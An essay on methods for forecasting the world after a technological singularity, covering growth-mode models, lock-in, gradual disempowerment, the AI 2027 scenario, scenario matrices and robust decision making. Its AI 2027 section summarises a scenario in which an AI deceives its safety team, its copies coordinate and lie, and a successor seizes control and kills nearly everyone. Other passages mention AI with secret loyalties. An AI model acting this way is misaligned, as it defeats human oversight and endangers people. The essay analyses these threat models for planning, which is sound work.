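where a controls how suddenly the change happens. At a = 1 the two economies simply add up. When a is large, only the larger one counts, so the switch is sharp, and when a is near zero, the switch is very slow. The best fit was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which competed for the same land and labour, and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry, which helped each other.

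| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Faster than the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | About 140 times |

World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. The model's doubling time for industry is shorter, at 6.3 years, because in the model the world of 2000 is still in the middle of a slow transition.

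If the next mode is faster than industry by one of the three ratios in the table, its doubling time will be between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. In Hanson's illustration, a new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, and within six years the economy grows by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years. He was less sure of the date. Different assumptions about what stays constant from one mode to the next put the transition in 1976, 1996, 2067, 2072, 2075 or 2120.

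Someone who extends the price curve for one technology, such as solar panels, assumes that whatever produced the past prices will continue. Hanson assumes that the present process will be replaced, as hunting and farming were, and that the next replacement will resemble earlier ones. His forecast can therefore cover a change in the underlying process, but it rests on only three past revolutions, while the solar forecast has perhaps thirty yearly measurements.

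The three ratios happen to be close together, which makes the forecast look more precise than it is. If we assume that there will be a next mode and treat the logarithms of the ratios as a random sample from a normal distribution, a 95 per cent prediction interval for its doubling time runs from three days to eight weeks. A sceptic might leave out the growth of brains because it wasn't economic growth. Under the same assumptions, the two remaining ratios give an interval from under an hour to twelve years, which includes the possibility that the next mode is no faster than industry.

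The answer also depends on the doubling time used for industry. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson used the observed fifteen years, which makes industry only about sixty times as fast as farming. Another speed-up of that size would give a doubling time of three months instead of two weeks. In the December 2000 version of his growth paper, he describes the evidence for a mode that doubles in days as only weakly suggestive.

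The early data are poor as well. Hanson had 54 data points, only two of them from before 10,000 BC, so his hunting mode is based on very little data. Garfinkel examined several sets of ancient data in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) and found most of them extremely unreliable. One widely used series for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seems to come from a single speculative paragraph in an old book.

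Growth since 2000 offers a small test of the model. Its equation implies that world output should have grown by a factor of about 2.7 between 2000 and 2019, as industry took over more of the economy. Output only doubled, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020). Hanson had found a similar weakness when he fitted the model to data up to 1900. That fit got the new doubling time almost exactly right, at 6.4 years, but put the transition forty years later than the fit to the full data did.

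Roodman prefers a model without separate modes. He adds random shocks to the earlier growth equation with the exponent φ. He estimates φ at 1.55 for world output since 10,000 BC, so the curve reaches infinity, with a median date of 2047. He takes this as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest and might grow enormously or collapse, though he doesn't believe output will become infinite.

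Neither model is clearly better. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who commented on Garfinkel's findings, pointed out that three separate exponentials need more adjustable numbers than one accelerating curve and fit the period after 1500 badly. But Roodman, also commenting on Garfinkel's work, conceded that the economy of 1820 was larger than his smooth model predicted, and that growth might well speed up in episodes. He added that Hanson's logic could extend beyond one more mode. If another followed that was a hundred times faster again, the economy would double in hours or less, and the sequence of modes would also run towards a singularity.

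Both models are evidence that growth rates can change greatly, so a forecaster should doubt that the later economy will keep growing at 3 per cent a year. Neither model describes who will own what the economy produces.

### Lock-in

Lock-in is a state in which values or institutions become so stable that later events can hardly change them. Past empires and churches changed because their founders died, their successors disagreed, their officials disobeyed or their enemies defeated them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AI as capable as humans in all intellectual work could remove each of these causes. An institution run by such systems could pursue the same aims for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

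The argument starts with information storage. Suppose each copy of a bit has one chance in a million of flipping in a given year, independently of the others, and a machine compares the copies every year and restores the majority value. A single copy is likely to flip within a million years. With seven copies, an error requires at least four to flip in the same year, which has a chance of about 3.5 × 10⁻²³. A constitution a billion bits long would then have about one chance in thirty million of any error in a million years.

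A perfectly preserved text can still be ambiguous. Americans have disagreed for more than two centuries about what their constitution means, even though its full text survives. Finnveden and his co-authors answer that the institution could also preserve minds. It could store AI systems that understand the founders' intentions, or even emulations of the founders, and consult a fresh copy whenever a new question came up. The copy wouldn't have drifted, because it would have been switched off since it was stored.

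The institution would also have to survive its enemies. With a constant 1 per cent risk of collapse each year, it would have an even chance of lasting 69 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the annual risk would have to be less than one in a million. Finnveden and his co-authors therefore assume that the institution begins with overwhelming power, for instance because most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create it. They also assume that its builders can make AI systems that reliably pursue the intended aims. That problem is unsolved, and it also weakens the track hypothesis.

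They claim only that lock-in will become possible. If someone chooses it, decisions made in a few years could settle the character of the world for longer than humans have existed. *Here Are The Pathways* lists ways a small group might use AI to seize this kind of power, such as building systems with secret loyalties, improving surveillance, or successfully giving AI bad values. Lock-in would make detailed forecasts of the year 1,000,000 easier in one respect, since anyone who knew the founding document would know a great deal about the world. Forecasts made before that document was written would still be as hard as predicting who would write it.

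### Losing control without anyone choosing it

Humans could lose power without anyone seizing it, a process Kulveit and colleagues (2025) call gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they depend on human work and cooperation. A government that needs its citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content. If AI does that work better and more cheaply, the dependence disappears.

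Each step can make sense for whoever takes it. A company replaces its staff with AI because its competitors have done so, and a government relies on AI officials because they make fewer mistakes. People let AI write what they read because they enjoy it more. Even if every AI system does exactly what its operator wants, the institutions as a whole could gradually stop serving people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this path as unintentional and caused by many agents. In its example, AI spreads through the economy until people can't find jobs that pay for their basic needs.

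Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose their jobs can also respond by voting, striking, sabotaging machines or starting new parties. Given what historians and sociologists know about earlier technologies, he thinks it implausible that a society would slide towards disaster without serious opposition. He also expects people to react before the machines arrive. When depositors believe that a bank will fail, their withdrawals make it fail, even if it was sound. Expecting a technological singularity might similarly cause conflict and sudden political change, which Jedlička calls a social singularity, even if the technology never gets that far.

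*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* adds that a slow danger gives people time to study it and respond, perhaps with the help of AI. Well-designed AI might even increase human control by making better decisions than selfish or incompetent politicians.

These objections are strongest for the early stages, when employers and governments still need people. A strike has little effect if nobody needs the workers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people's bargaining power to shrink during the period when they would need it. Neither side has measured whether resistance would come early enough. Jedlička shows that a smooth decline is only one of many possible paths, but he doesn't estimate how likely the others are.

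### One powerful agent or many

These forecasts conflict because they make different assumptions about how many agents hold power. The track hypothesis assumes that one agent, or a group with a single set of values, can arrange the world as it likes, while Hanson's em economy and gradual disempowerment assume that nobody can. We need to know an agent's values to forecast a world it rules alone. Values matter less when many agents compete, because those that spend resources on anything except growth and defence fall behind.

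Competition can quickly make one group much richer than another. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth in an economy where reinvested wealth doubles every month. One reinvests everything, and the other spends part of its income on art, so its wealth grows only 90 per cent as fast. After 100 months, the first group is 1,024 times as rich as the second. Art could still return later, because a patient group that loved art could reinvest everything until the competition ended and then build museums. Competition therefore favours certain behaviour while it lasts, but may not determine what agents ultimately want.

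The number of agents can matter more to a forecast than the technology. If one government controls all copying of emulations, it can allow few copies and keep wages high, or make trillions and keep wages low. If many rivals own the emulations, wages fall to the cost of hardware. The same happens if the rivals instead own AI systems that can do all the same work. Some features of the later world depend more on the technology. Whether its inhabitants fall in love, for example, depends much more on whether they are copies of humans than on the number of agents.

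The number also affects the probabilities. If a forecaster thinks that the chance of subsistence wages is 5 per cent under a single ruler and 80 per cent under many rivals, and gives a single ruler a 20 per cent chance, the overall probability is

0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.65

If the chance of a single ruler is 80 per cent instead, the answer falls to 0.20. These figures are invented, but two forecasters who disagreed only about the chance of a single ruler would differ this much about how most workers live.

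Bostrom's *What Is a Singleton?* (2006) introduced the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A world dictatorship could be one, and so could a democratic world government with eight billion citizens. A forecaster therefore needs to count the parties that could defy the others and survive, rather than the number of minds.

Technology still matters because it influences how many competitors there are. As Davidson and colleagues argued, a rapid software explosion could put one company far ahead, while growth that needed new factories would spread power more widely. Jedlička describes leading AI research in the United States as currently controlled by seven large technology companies and a handful of others, with a parallel effort backed by the Chinese state. There are enough competitors for intense competition, but few enough that they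 could conceivably reach an agreement.

The number of competitors could also change after the singularity. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman argued that competition among emulations would favour groups of copies that trusted one another completely and would sacrifice themselves for the group. Such a group could outperform rivals whose members had to watch each other for cheating, and might eventually become powerful enough to end the competition. A world that began with millions of competing minds could then come under the control of one group, whose values would shape what happened next.

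## Writing scenarios when no trend can be trusted

A forecaster who can't tell whether one agent or many will hold power can still work out what each case would be like. Each of these accounts is a scenario, an internally consistent description of a possible future. Unlike a forecast, a scenario in which the economy shrinks isn't wrong if growth continues, because its author claimed only that a shrinking economy was possible and worth preparing for. Scenarios are therefore attractive when nobody trusts the data, but bad ones are hard to identify for the same reason.

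Herman Kahn wrote scenarios at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. He wanted officers to think through how a nuclear war might begin and end, although no two nuclear powers had ever fought one. Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, brought the method into business. In the early 1970s he presented Shell's managers with a scenario in which oil-producing countries forced up the price of oil. Those countries did so in October 1973, and Shell reportedly reacted faster than its competitors. Most of this account comes from people who worked at Shell, and nobody has counted how many scenario exercises failed to help.

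Wack started from what he called predetermined elements, events that were already on their way. He compared them to the flood that reaches people downstream within days of heavy rain on the upper Ganges. In 1972 he knew which governments controlled the oil and how fast demand was growing. Someone writing scenarios for the world after a singularity may have no predetermined elements to start from except the laws of physics.

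### The price of detail

A scenario has to be specific enough for readers to imagine it, but every added detail makes it less likely to come true. For any events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

which can't be greater than P(A). If a story has ten steps, and each has a 90 per cent chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole story has a chance of 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. At 80 per cent a step, the chance is 11 per cent.

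Readers often judge a scenario more likely when it has more detail. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second event can't be more likely, since it includes the first, but the typical estimate for it was 0.47 per cent, against 0.14 per cent for the break alone. They published the result in 1983 and called the mistake the conjunction fallacy. The longer story is easier to believe because the invasion gives a reason for the break.

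Multiplying the chances of all ten steps, however, gives the chance of the exact story, which can be much lower than the chance of its ending. If the ending needs only three of the ten steps, its chance is at least 0.9³, or 73 per cent, and other routes to the same ending could raise it. A critic who multiplies the chances of every step in a long scenario will make its ending look much less likely than it is.

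### *AI 2027*

The best-known detailed story about superintelligence is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the group. In a shorter scenario he wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he anticipated models that reason step by step, American controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. He also expected AI propaganda to play a larger part than it has so far.

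The team wrote the new story one period at a time, starting with mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then scrapped that draft and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the companies and governments involved, and on comments from more than 100 readers. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it engaging. If Tversky and Kahneman are right, this probably also made the story seem more likely.

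In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses each AI model to help build the next. By March 2027 its model Agent-3 is a better programmer than any human, and by September Agent-4 is a better AI researcher. OpenBrain's safety team then finds signs that Agent-4 is deceiving it. With a Chinese rival two months behind, a committee of managers and officials must decide whether to keep using the model.

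In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4, and the successor becomes a trusted adviser to the American government. In 2029 it makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart that both governments mistake for a peace agreement. A single AI replaces them both, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

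In the "slowdown" ending, the same vote goes the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate, questions the copies separately and catches them in contradictory lies. It then shuts down Agent-4 and builds models that reason in readable English. Humans stay in control, but only through a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials, including the President.

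The AI Futures Project says where it becomes less confident in its forecast. Up to the end of 2026, the forecast mostly extends trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI speeds up AI research, and the project thinks the progress from AI that matches a competent research engineer to AI that is better than humans at everything could plausibly take five times as long as depicted, or a fifth as long. At October 2027, the project also warns that it has to guess the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans in most fields, which it compares to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

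AI 2027 also becomes less detailed as it goes on. It has an entry for every month of 2027 but, in the race ending, only one each for 2028, 2029 and 2030, and a single paragraph on 2035. In that paragraph, rings of satellites made from planetary material circle the Sun, laboratories and data centres cover the Earth, and creatures bred to resemble humans sit in offices and approve of everything. AI 2027 derives these features from the goals it gives Agent-4, which include doing impressive research and gaining approval. This applies Bostrom's track hypothesis, and its accuracy depends on whether the guess about those goals is right.

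### Criticisms and replies

Many readers took the title as a firm date. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been the year they thought most likely, while their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can differ a great deal. If someone gives 2027 a 15 per cent chance and every other year less, 2027 is their most likely year, but they may still think the event will probably happen after 2030.

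The calculations behind the date also had faults. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal criticised the timelines model in detail and pointed out that a published curve didn't match it. The authors corrected the curve, and their July revisions moved the median date a year and a half later.

*Thoughts on AI 2027*, from MIRI, the institute that supported Yudkowsky's work, praises the scenario but calls the race ending the only realistic path, because the slowdown ending depends on "wildly optimistic miracles". The scenario's writers had acknowledged in a footnote that the hopeful ending was harder to write because they had to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. They also said they were recommending neither ending.

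The scenario assumes that a single company, OpenBrain, leads its American rivals by three to nine months, but by early 2026 the team that wrote it estimated the real lead at no more than two months. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Veld, 2026) therefore presents a variant in which two strong competitors are only a month behind. Changing one assumption is a good use of a detailed scenario because readers can see which later events depended on it.

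Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, addressed the conjunction problem in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He agreed that a vague account is more likely to be true, but said that a specific hypothesis is worth working out even when it is unlikely. This is a fair defence of writing the story, but it gives readers no reason to expect the story to happen.

### Grading the first year

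Lifland and Kokotajlo also used their scenario to measure how fast events were moving. In this method, a forecaster writes a detailed path, waits, checks whether events are roughly on it, and then speeds up or slows down the rest of the path to match. They did this in February 2026 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and found that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace, while the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed.

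The predictions varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The scenario also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of the year, but it reached only 74.5. Flaws in the test may explain part of this shortfall. In 2026, OpenAI audited the test and found faulty marking in hard problems that made up about a sixth of the whole set.

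The largest doubt concerns "uplift", or how much AI speeds up AI research. After publication, a METR experiment found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down, so the authors lowered their uplift estimate for early 2025. Suppose they had first thought that AI made research 1.2 times as fast, then decided that the true figure had been 1.05 and had risen to 1.2 by December. Comparing December with the original estimate would show no progress, even though uplift had risen during the year. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project confirmed that this had affected the grade and said that the absolute level of uplift was still very uncertain.

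The way the scores are averaged matters too. A plain average of the 15 individual predictions gives 75 per cent, but seven of them concern computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average across categories. To see what difference the choice of average makes, let t₀ be the date of publication, t the date of an event in the story and p the pace. The event should then happen at

t₀ + (t − t₀) / p

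In the scenario, the takeoff from fully automated programming to superintelligence lasts all of 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. With p = 0.65, the takeoff runs from late 2027 to mid-2029, and with p = 0.75, from August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved the p = 0.65 range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

Later evidence has mostly pointed to a faster pace. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made the group's expected dates slightly earlier, after they had moved later during 2025.

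None of this helps a reader choose between the endings. The race and slowdown stories are identical until October 2027, so any observation from 2025 or 2026 is equally likely under both. A commenter on the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* argued that revenue and test scores can be graded now, but claims about whether a model has the intended goals cannot. The grading therefore mostly tests the story's trend-based predictions rather than its account of the world after a singularity.

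### A story without a singularity

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject the premise that AI will become something like a separate, superintelligent species. They describe present AI as a normal technology, predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and recommend treating it as one. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

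Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with people still in control and spending more of their working time supervising machines. Their prediction depends on separating stages that *AI 2027* combines. In Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, researchers first invent a method, companies then turn it into products, and people and organisations slowly adopt the products and adapt to them. A better model speeds up only the first stage, and the later ones can take decades. Factory owners needed that long to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

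*AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, something unprecedented could still follow, because it would also start gradually. The objection is sound, and it applies equally to people who treat rapidly rising test scores as proof of a coming takeover. Reports of automated research at AI companies and of slow adoption at ordinary firms can both be accurate, because the first concern AI's development and the second its use.

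The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. In a joint article in late 2025, they agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a much stronger general AI, and that such a system would not be normal if people built and deployed it soon. They mainly disagree about whether that will happen. *AI as Normal Technology* therefore offers little guidance on the world after a singularity, but it is a valuable account of how one might never occur.

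Detailed stories are most useful for exposing an assumption like this. A model with many parts can depend on a single number that nobody has examined closely. The same forum discussion quotes Alexander's later review of an AI forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. She was close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 per cent a year, mainly because of one paper about an easy task. The actual figure was about 200 per cent. Over five years, algorithms improve 3.7-fold at the first rate and 243-fold at the second. Cotra had said she was least sure of this number, so readers knew which assumption to check.

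### Two axes and four worlds

Planners who distrust a single scenario usually write several. The most common method, which the former Shell planner Peter Schwartz popularised in the 1990s, begins with a list of everything that might shape the future. The planners pick the two factors that seem most important and most uncertain, and draw them as crossing axes. They then name and write a scenario for each quarter of the diagram. If one axis is slow or fast progress in AI and the other is concentrated or dispersed ownership, the four scenarios include one where a single company gets far ahead of the rest and one where cheap AI slowly reaches everybody.

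The method is easy to teach, and it stops people from treating one future as normal and the rest as variations on it. But four scenarios cover very few of the possible futures. If ten yes-or-no questions matter, there are 1,024 possible combinations of answers. Two axes settle two of the questions, so each quarter contains 256 combinations, and the writer picks one of them, often without noticing. The ten questions also allow 45 different pairs of axes, each of which would produce a different set of scenarios.

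Planners choose the two axes by asking which uncertainties matter to them now. In 1965 a sensible group might have picked war or peace between the superpowers and fast or slow population growth. All four of its scenarios would probably have included a Soviet Union, and none would have included the internet. Chislenko observed that people watch whichever quantity is about to peak, and this applies to axes as well as curves. A singularity makes the problem worse, because an axis may stop meaning anything. Whether unemployment will be high or low matters to a government today, but it doesn't distinguish one scenario from another in a world without jobs.

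### Porter's matrix

Mitchell Porter suggested a more thorough approach in the 1998 symposium on Vinge's essay. He proposed collecting every scenario about the singularity, including those in which it doesn't happen, and finding the assumptions that distinguish them. Each assumption could be treated as an answer to a question, and the questions would form the axes of a "scenario matrix" in which each cell was a possible set of answers. Existing scenarios would fill some cells, and the empty ones would represent kinds of future that nobody had worked out.

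This is a form of morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s and used to list possible kinds of jet engine. The table applies it to the post-singularity world a hundred years after the transition begins.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| How many agents are dominant? | One; a few; many |
| Whose values do they follow? | A small group's; humanity's broadly; those of AI systems, which no person chose |
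| How long did the transition take? | Under a year; one to ten years; decades |
| What is the role of humans? | They make the main decisions; they live without power; none survive |
| How far does civilisation reach? | Earth; the solar system; other stars |

Five questions with three answers each give 3⁵, or 243, combinations. A forecaster can start by checking pairs of answers instead of whole combinations. There are ten pairs of questions and nine pairs of answers for each, so this takes 90 checks. Each impossible pair rules out up to 27 combinations.

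Three pairs contradict each other almost by definition. If the dominant agents follow humanity's values, humanity hasn't died out. If they follow values that no person chose, humans aren't making the main decisions. And if there are many independent agents, they don't all follow one small group. Removing these pairs leaves 162 worlds. A transition of under a year would probably leave one or a few developers far ahead, so worlds that combine such a transition with many dominant agents can also be excluded, though with less certainty. That leaves 150.

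Some pairs look impossible but pass the check. One dominant agent could extend to other stars, even though signals take years to reach them, if its colonies all follow the same instructions. A small group's values could outlast the human species if machines kept obeying founders who had died.

Other exclusions can depend on a hidden forecast. For example, someone might rule out futures in which many independent agents are all still on Earth, because at least one agent would probably want to expand. This would reduce the total to 142, but it assumes that the agents can easily settle space, so it would also exclude the future that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. It would exclude the world of *The Age of Em* too, if someone entered it in the matrix without noticing that Hanson was describing an era that might last only a year or two. Anyone who rules out a future as inconsistent should therefore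 write down the reason.

The race ending of *AI 2027* fits in one of the 150 cells, with one agent, values nobody chose, a transition of under a year, no surviving humans and, if we extrapolate from its last paragraph, expansion to other stars. Many cells have no well-known scenario. In one of them, people spend decades handing every important decision to a few AI systems, which follow humanity's values faithfully and settle other stars while humans live comfortably without power. Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels imagine something similar, but forecasters have paid it much less attention than conquest or extinction. An empty cell is a reason to ask whether forecasters have overlooked that world, but it isn't evidence that the world is likely.

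Checking pairs won't catch every contradiction. A single dominant AI, unchosen values and a transition lasting decades are compatible in pairs, but all three together require people to spend decades failing to stop one AI whose values they didn't choose. The matrix also grows quickly. Ten questions with three answers each would need only 405 pairwise checks but would produce 59,049 worlds. The matrix can't include a question nobody has thought of. Some of its existing questions may also have to be removed. If minds merge and divide as Vinge imagined, "How many agents are there?" may have no answer.

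### Dator's four kinds of future

The political scientist Jim Dator, at the University of Hawaii, sorted futures by their overall shape. He collected images of the future from many cultures, plans and novels, and concluded that nearly all of them belonged to one of four kinds:

- Growth: the economy and present institutions continue to expand.
- Collapse: society breaks down, through war, disease, scarcity or some other failure.
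- Discipline: people restrain themselves or each other to protect something they value or to stay within a limit.
- Transformation: technology or a change in beliefs ends the familiar forms of human life.

These archetypes don't depend on any trend, and they are a quick test of whether a set of scenarios is too narrow. A company that has written four growth scenarios will notice that it has none about collapse. But the archetypes are coarse for post-singularity worlds, which are all transformations by definition. A universe of park benches, *The Age of Em* and the end of *AI 2027* all fall in the same category.

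A forecaster can get more out of the archetypes by applying them again to the world after a singularity. The new civilisation might expand through space, destroy itself in a war between machines, or live under a single ruler that limits copying and growth. It might also undergo another transformation as great as the last, as Roodman's extension of Hanson's growth modes suggests. Most detailed scenarios cover only the first of these outcomes, in which the superintelligence wins and then keeps growing.

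### What each method needs

A method can work beyond the prediction horizon only if it doesn't rely on anything the singularity removes. The singularity is most likely to remove stable trends, a known set of actors, and probabilities that informed people can agree on.

Expert polling shows the difficulty with probabilities. In the Delphi method, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s, a panel of experts answers questions anonymously. The organisers send back a summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts may then revise their answers. Anonymity keeps a famous or forceful member from dominating. RAND's 1964 report, whose forecasts did poorly in Mullins's study, was an early Delphi exercise.

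Answers usually move closer together from round to round, but agreement isn't accuracy. Suppose each of n experts has a typical error of σ, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ. The typical error of their average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging the forecasts of a hundred experts cuts the typical error by 90 per cent if their errors are independent, but by only 29 per cent if the correlation between any two experts' errors is 0.5. In the second case, adding more experts barely helps. People who forecast a singularity have read many of the same books and have no experience of one, so their errors are probably correlated. A panel's reasons may still be useful, because one member may raise a possibility that the others missed.

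| Method | Stable trend? | Known actors? | Agreed probabilities? | What it can still do beyond the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single detailed story | Yes, for the early chapters | Yes | No | Show what follows from one set of assumed goals |
| Two axes | No | Usually | No | Compare worlds, if both axes still mean something |
| Scenario matrix | No | No | No | Find combinations that nobody has examined |
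| Four archetypes | No | No | No | Reveal a missing kind of future |
| Delphi | Often, in the experts' reasoning | Usually | It tries to produce them | Collect reasons and questions |

The methods that need the least input also provide the least information. A matrix can list a world with a few rulers and powerless humans, but it can't convey what living there would be like, as a detailed story can. It makes sense to use the matrix first and then write stories for the cells that differ most from each other, rather than write one vivid story and treat the rest as departures from it. Choosing a policy then requires other methods for comparing the results.

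Official scenario sets have mostly avoided the problem by stopping early. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published AI scenarios that range from a stall to rapid acceleration, but they end in 2030. If superintelligence arrives in the 2030s, the official scenarios will have ended before it does. Such scenarios also rely on familiar actors. In one by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, investors lose enthusiasm for giant data centres, one EU country's best company almost catches up with its American and Chinese rivals, and governments then agree on a voluntary biosecurity framework through the OECD. This is a reasonable way to plan for the next few years, when ministries, companies and the OECD will probably still exist.

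## Choosing what to do without probabilities

A government could write four good scenarios, or list all 150 worlds in the scenario matrix, and still not know what to do. The textbook method is to choose the policy with the highest expected value, which requires a probability for each world. Car insurers can use this method because they have data on millions of accidents. There are no past singularities to estimate from, and people who study the subject disagree about the probabilities, how the later world would work, and even which worlds would be good.

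In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which analysts don't know, or decision-makers can't agree on, the right model of the world, the probabilities to put into it, or the value of the outcomes. They suggest that planners look for robust actions, meaning ones that would do tolerably well whatever happens, instead of asking what will happen. People who disagree about the future can still agree on a robust policy. For example, a minister who expects AI to take over the world and one who expects AI progress to stall could both support a law that makes AI companies report serious accidents.

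### Testing policies in thousands of futures

Robust decision making is a way of finding such policies with a computer:

1. Generate a large and varied set of futures, from hundreds to millions.
2. Calculate how each policy would do in each future.
3. Take the policy that looks best and search for futures in which it fails.
4. Revise the policy to deal with those failures, and test it again.

Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on economic growth and pollution in the twenty-first century, starting with fixed policies. Slightly speeding up the move to cleaner production looked good when they measured only welfare in rich countries. When the measure also included poor countries and the environment, this policy did badly in futures where the economy grew faster than it became cleaner. A crash programme did well in those futures but was an expensive overreaction in others.

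No fixed policy was robust, so they tried one that set a ten-year pollution target and adjusted its measures every year. This failed where the target proved very expensive to meet. They therefore added a rule that relaxed the target if the cost exceeded 1 per cent of a region's output, and called the result Safety Valve.

Safety Valve fell well short of the best available policy in only 51 of 2,278 futures. A stricter policy did better in those 51, so the researchers calculated how likely they would have to be to make the stricter policy the better choice overall. Each would have to be nearly ten times as likely as each of the other futures. At exactly ten times, the 51 would have a combined probability of

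(51 × 10) / (51 × 10 + 2,227) = 0.19

A government that is confident the true figure is well below 19 per cent can choose Safety Valve without settling on an exact number. The analysis uses probabilities only at the end, to answer one clear question. Lempert and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple model and drew no recommendations for real environmental policy from it.

### Regret

The shortfall they measured is called regret. If V(p, f) is the value of policy p's result in future f, then

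regret(p, f) = (highest value that any policy achieves in f) − V(p, f)

Suppose governments must choose a policy on advanced AI before anyone has built a superintelligence. They could put all development into a single international project, give many countries and companies access, or sign a treaty that limits the size of AI systems. How well each works depends on whether the technology lets one developer get far ahead, and on whether AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intended. The table scores each policy from 0 to 100 on how well people live after the singularity, with the regret in brackets. The numbers are invented for illustration.

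| Policy | One leader, reliable AI | One leader, unreliable AI | Many rivals, reliable AI | Many rivals, unreliable AI | Average score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single project | 90 (0) | 10 (50) | 50 (50) | 20 (30) | 42.5 | 50 |
| Wide access | 70 (20) | 0 (60) | 100 (0) | 50 (0) | 55 | 60 |
| Treaty limit | 60 (30) | 60 (0) | 70 (30) | 20 (30) | 52.5 | 30 |

Wide access has the highest average score, but if one developer gets ahead with unreliable AI, it scores 0 and the treaty scores 60. The treaty scores within 30 points of the best policy in every scenario, so someone who wants to minimise the largest regret will choose it.

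The average treats the four futures as equally likely, at 25 per cent each. If one leader with unreliable AI instead has probability p, and the other three futures share the rest equally, wide access has an expected score of 73.3 × (1 − p) and the treaty has 50 × (1 − p) + 60 × p. The treaty becomes the better choice once p exceeds 28 per cent. This is so close to 25 per cent that two governments choosing different policies from this table might disagree very little about the future.

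Minimising the largest regret gives a one-in-a-million future as much influence as a likely one. Adding a bad option can also change which policy the rule selects. Suppose a fourth policy scores 90 with many rivals and unreliable AI but 0 in every other future. Nobody would choose it, but it raises the treaty's regret in that future from 30 to 70, so wide access becomes the policy with the smallest maximum regret, at 60. A small regret doesn't mean a good outcome either. In a future where every policy ends in extinction, they all have a regret of zero. Lempert and colleagues knew of several such problems, which is why they used regret to explore many futures and value systems instead of following the rule mechanically.

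### Working back from an end state

In backcasting, a planner describes a desirable future and then works backwards to find the actions that would lead to it (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013, *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*). A planner can also work back from a feared future to find ways of preventing it.

For example, just before a small group locks in permanent control, it must have enough AI to defeat everyone else, and that AI must follow the group's orders even when they are illegal. Some time earlier, the group must have built or altered the AI without being stopped. If each condition is necessary, preventing any one of them prevents the outcome, and the planner doesn't need to know who would try or when. Independent inspectors who check AI systems for hidden instructions could prevent the earliest condition.

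This depends on finding conditions that are truly necessary. A planner in 1900 who worked back from the destruction of a city might have listed a nearby army or fleet as necessary, and would have missed the long-range missile. The earliest steps are the most reliable because they happen before the transition, while laws, companies and elections still work in familiar ways. Later steps, such as dividing up the resources of the solar system, are as hard to foresee as anything else after the transition.

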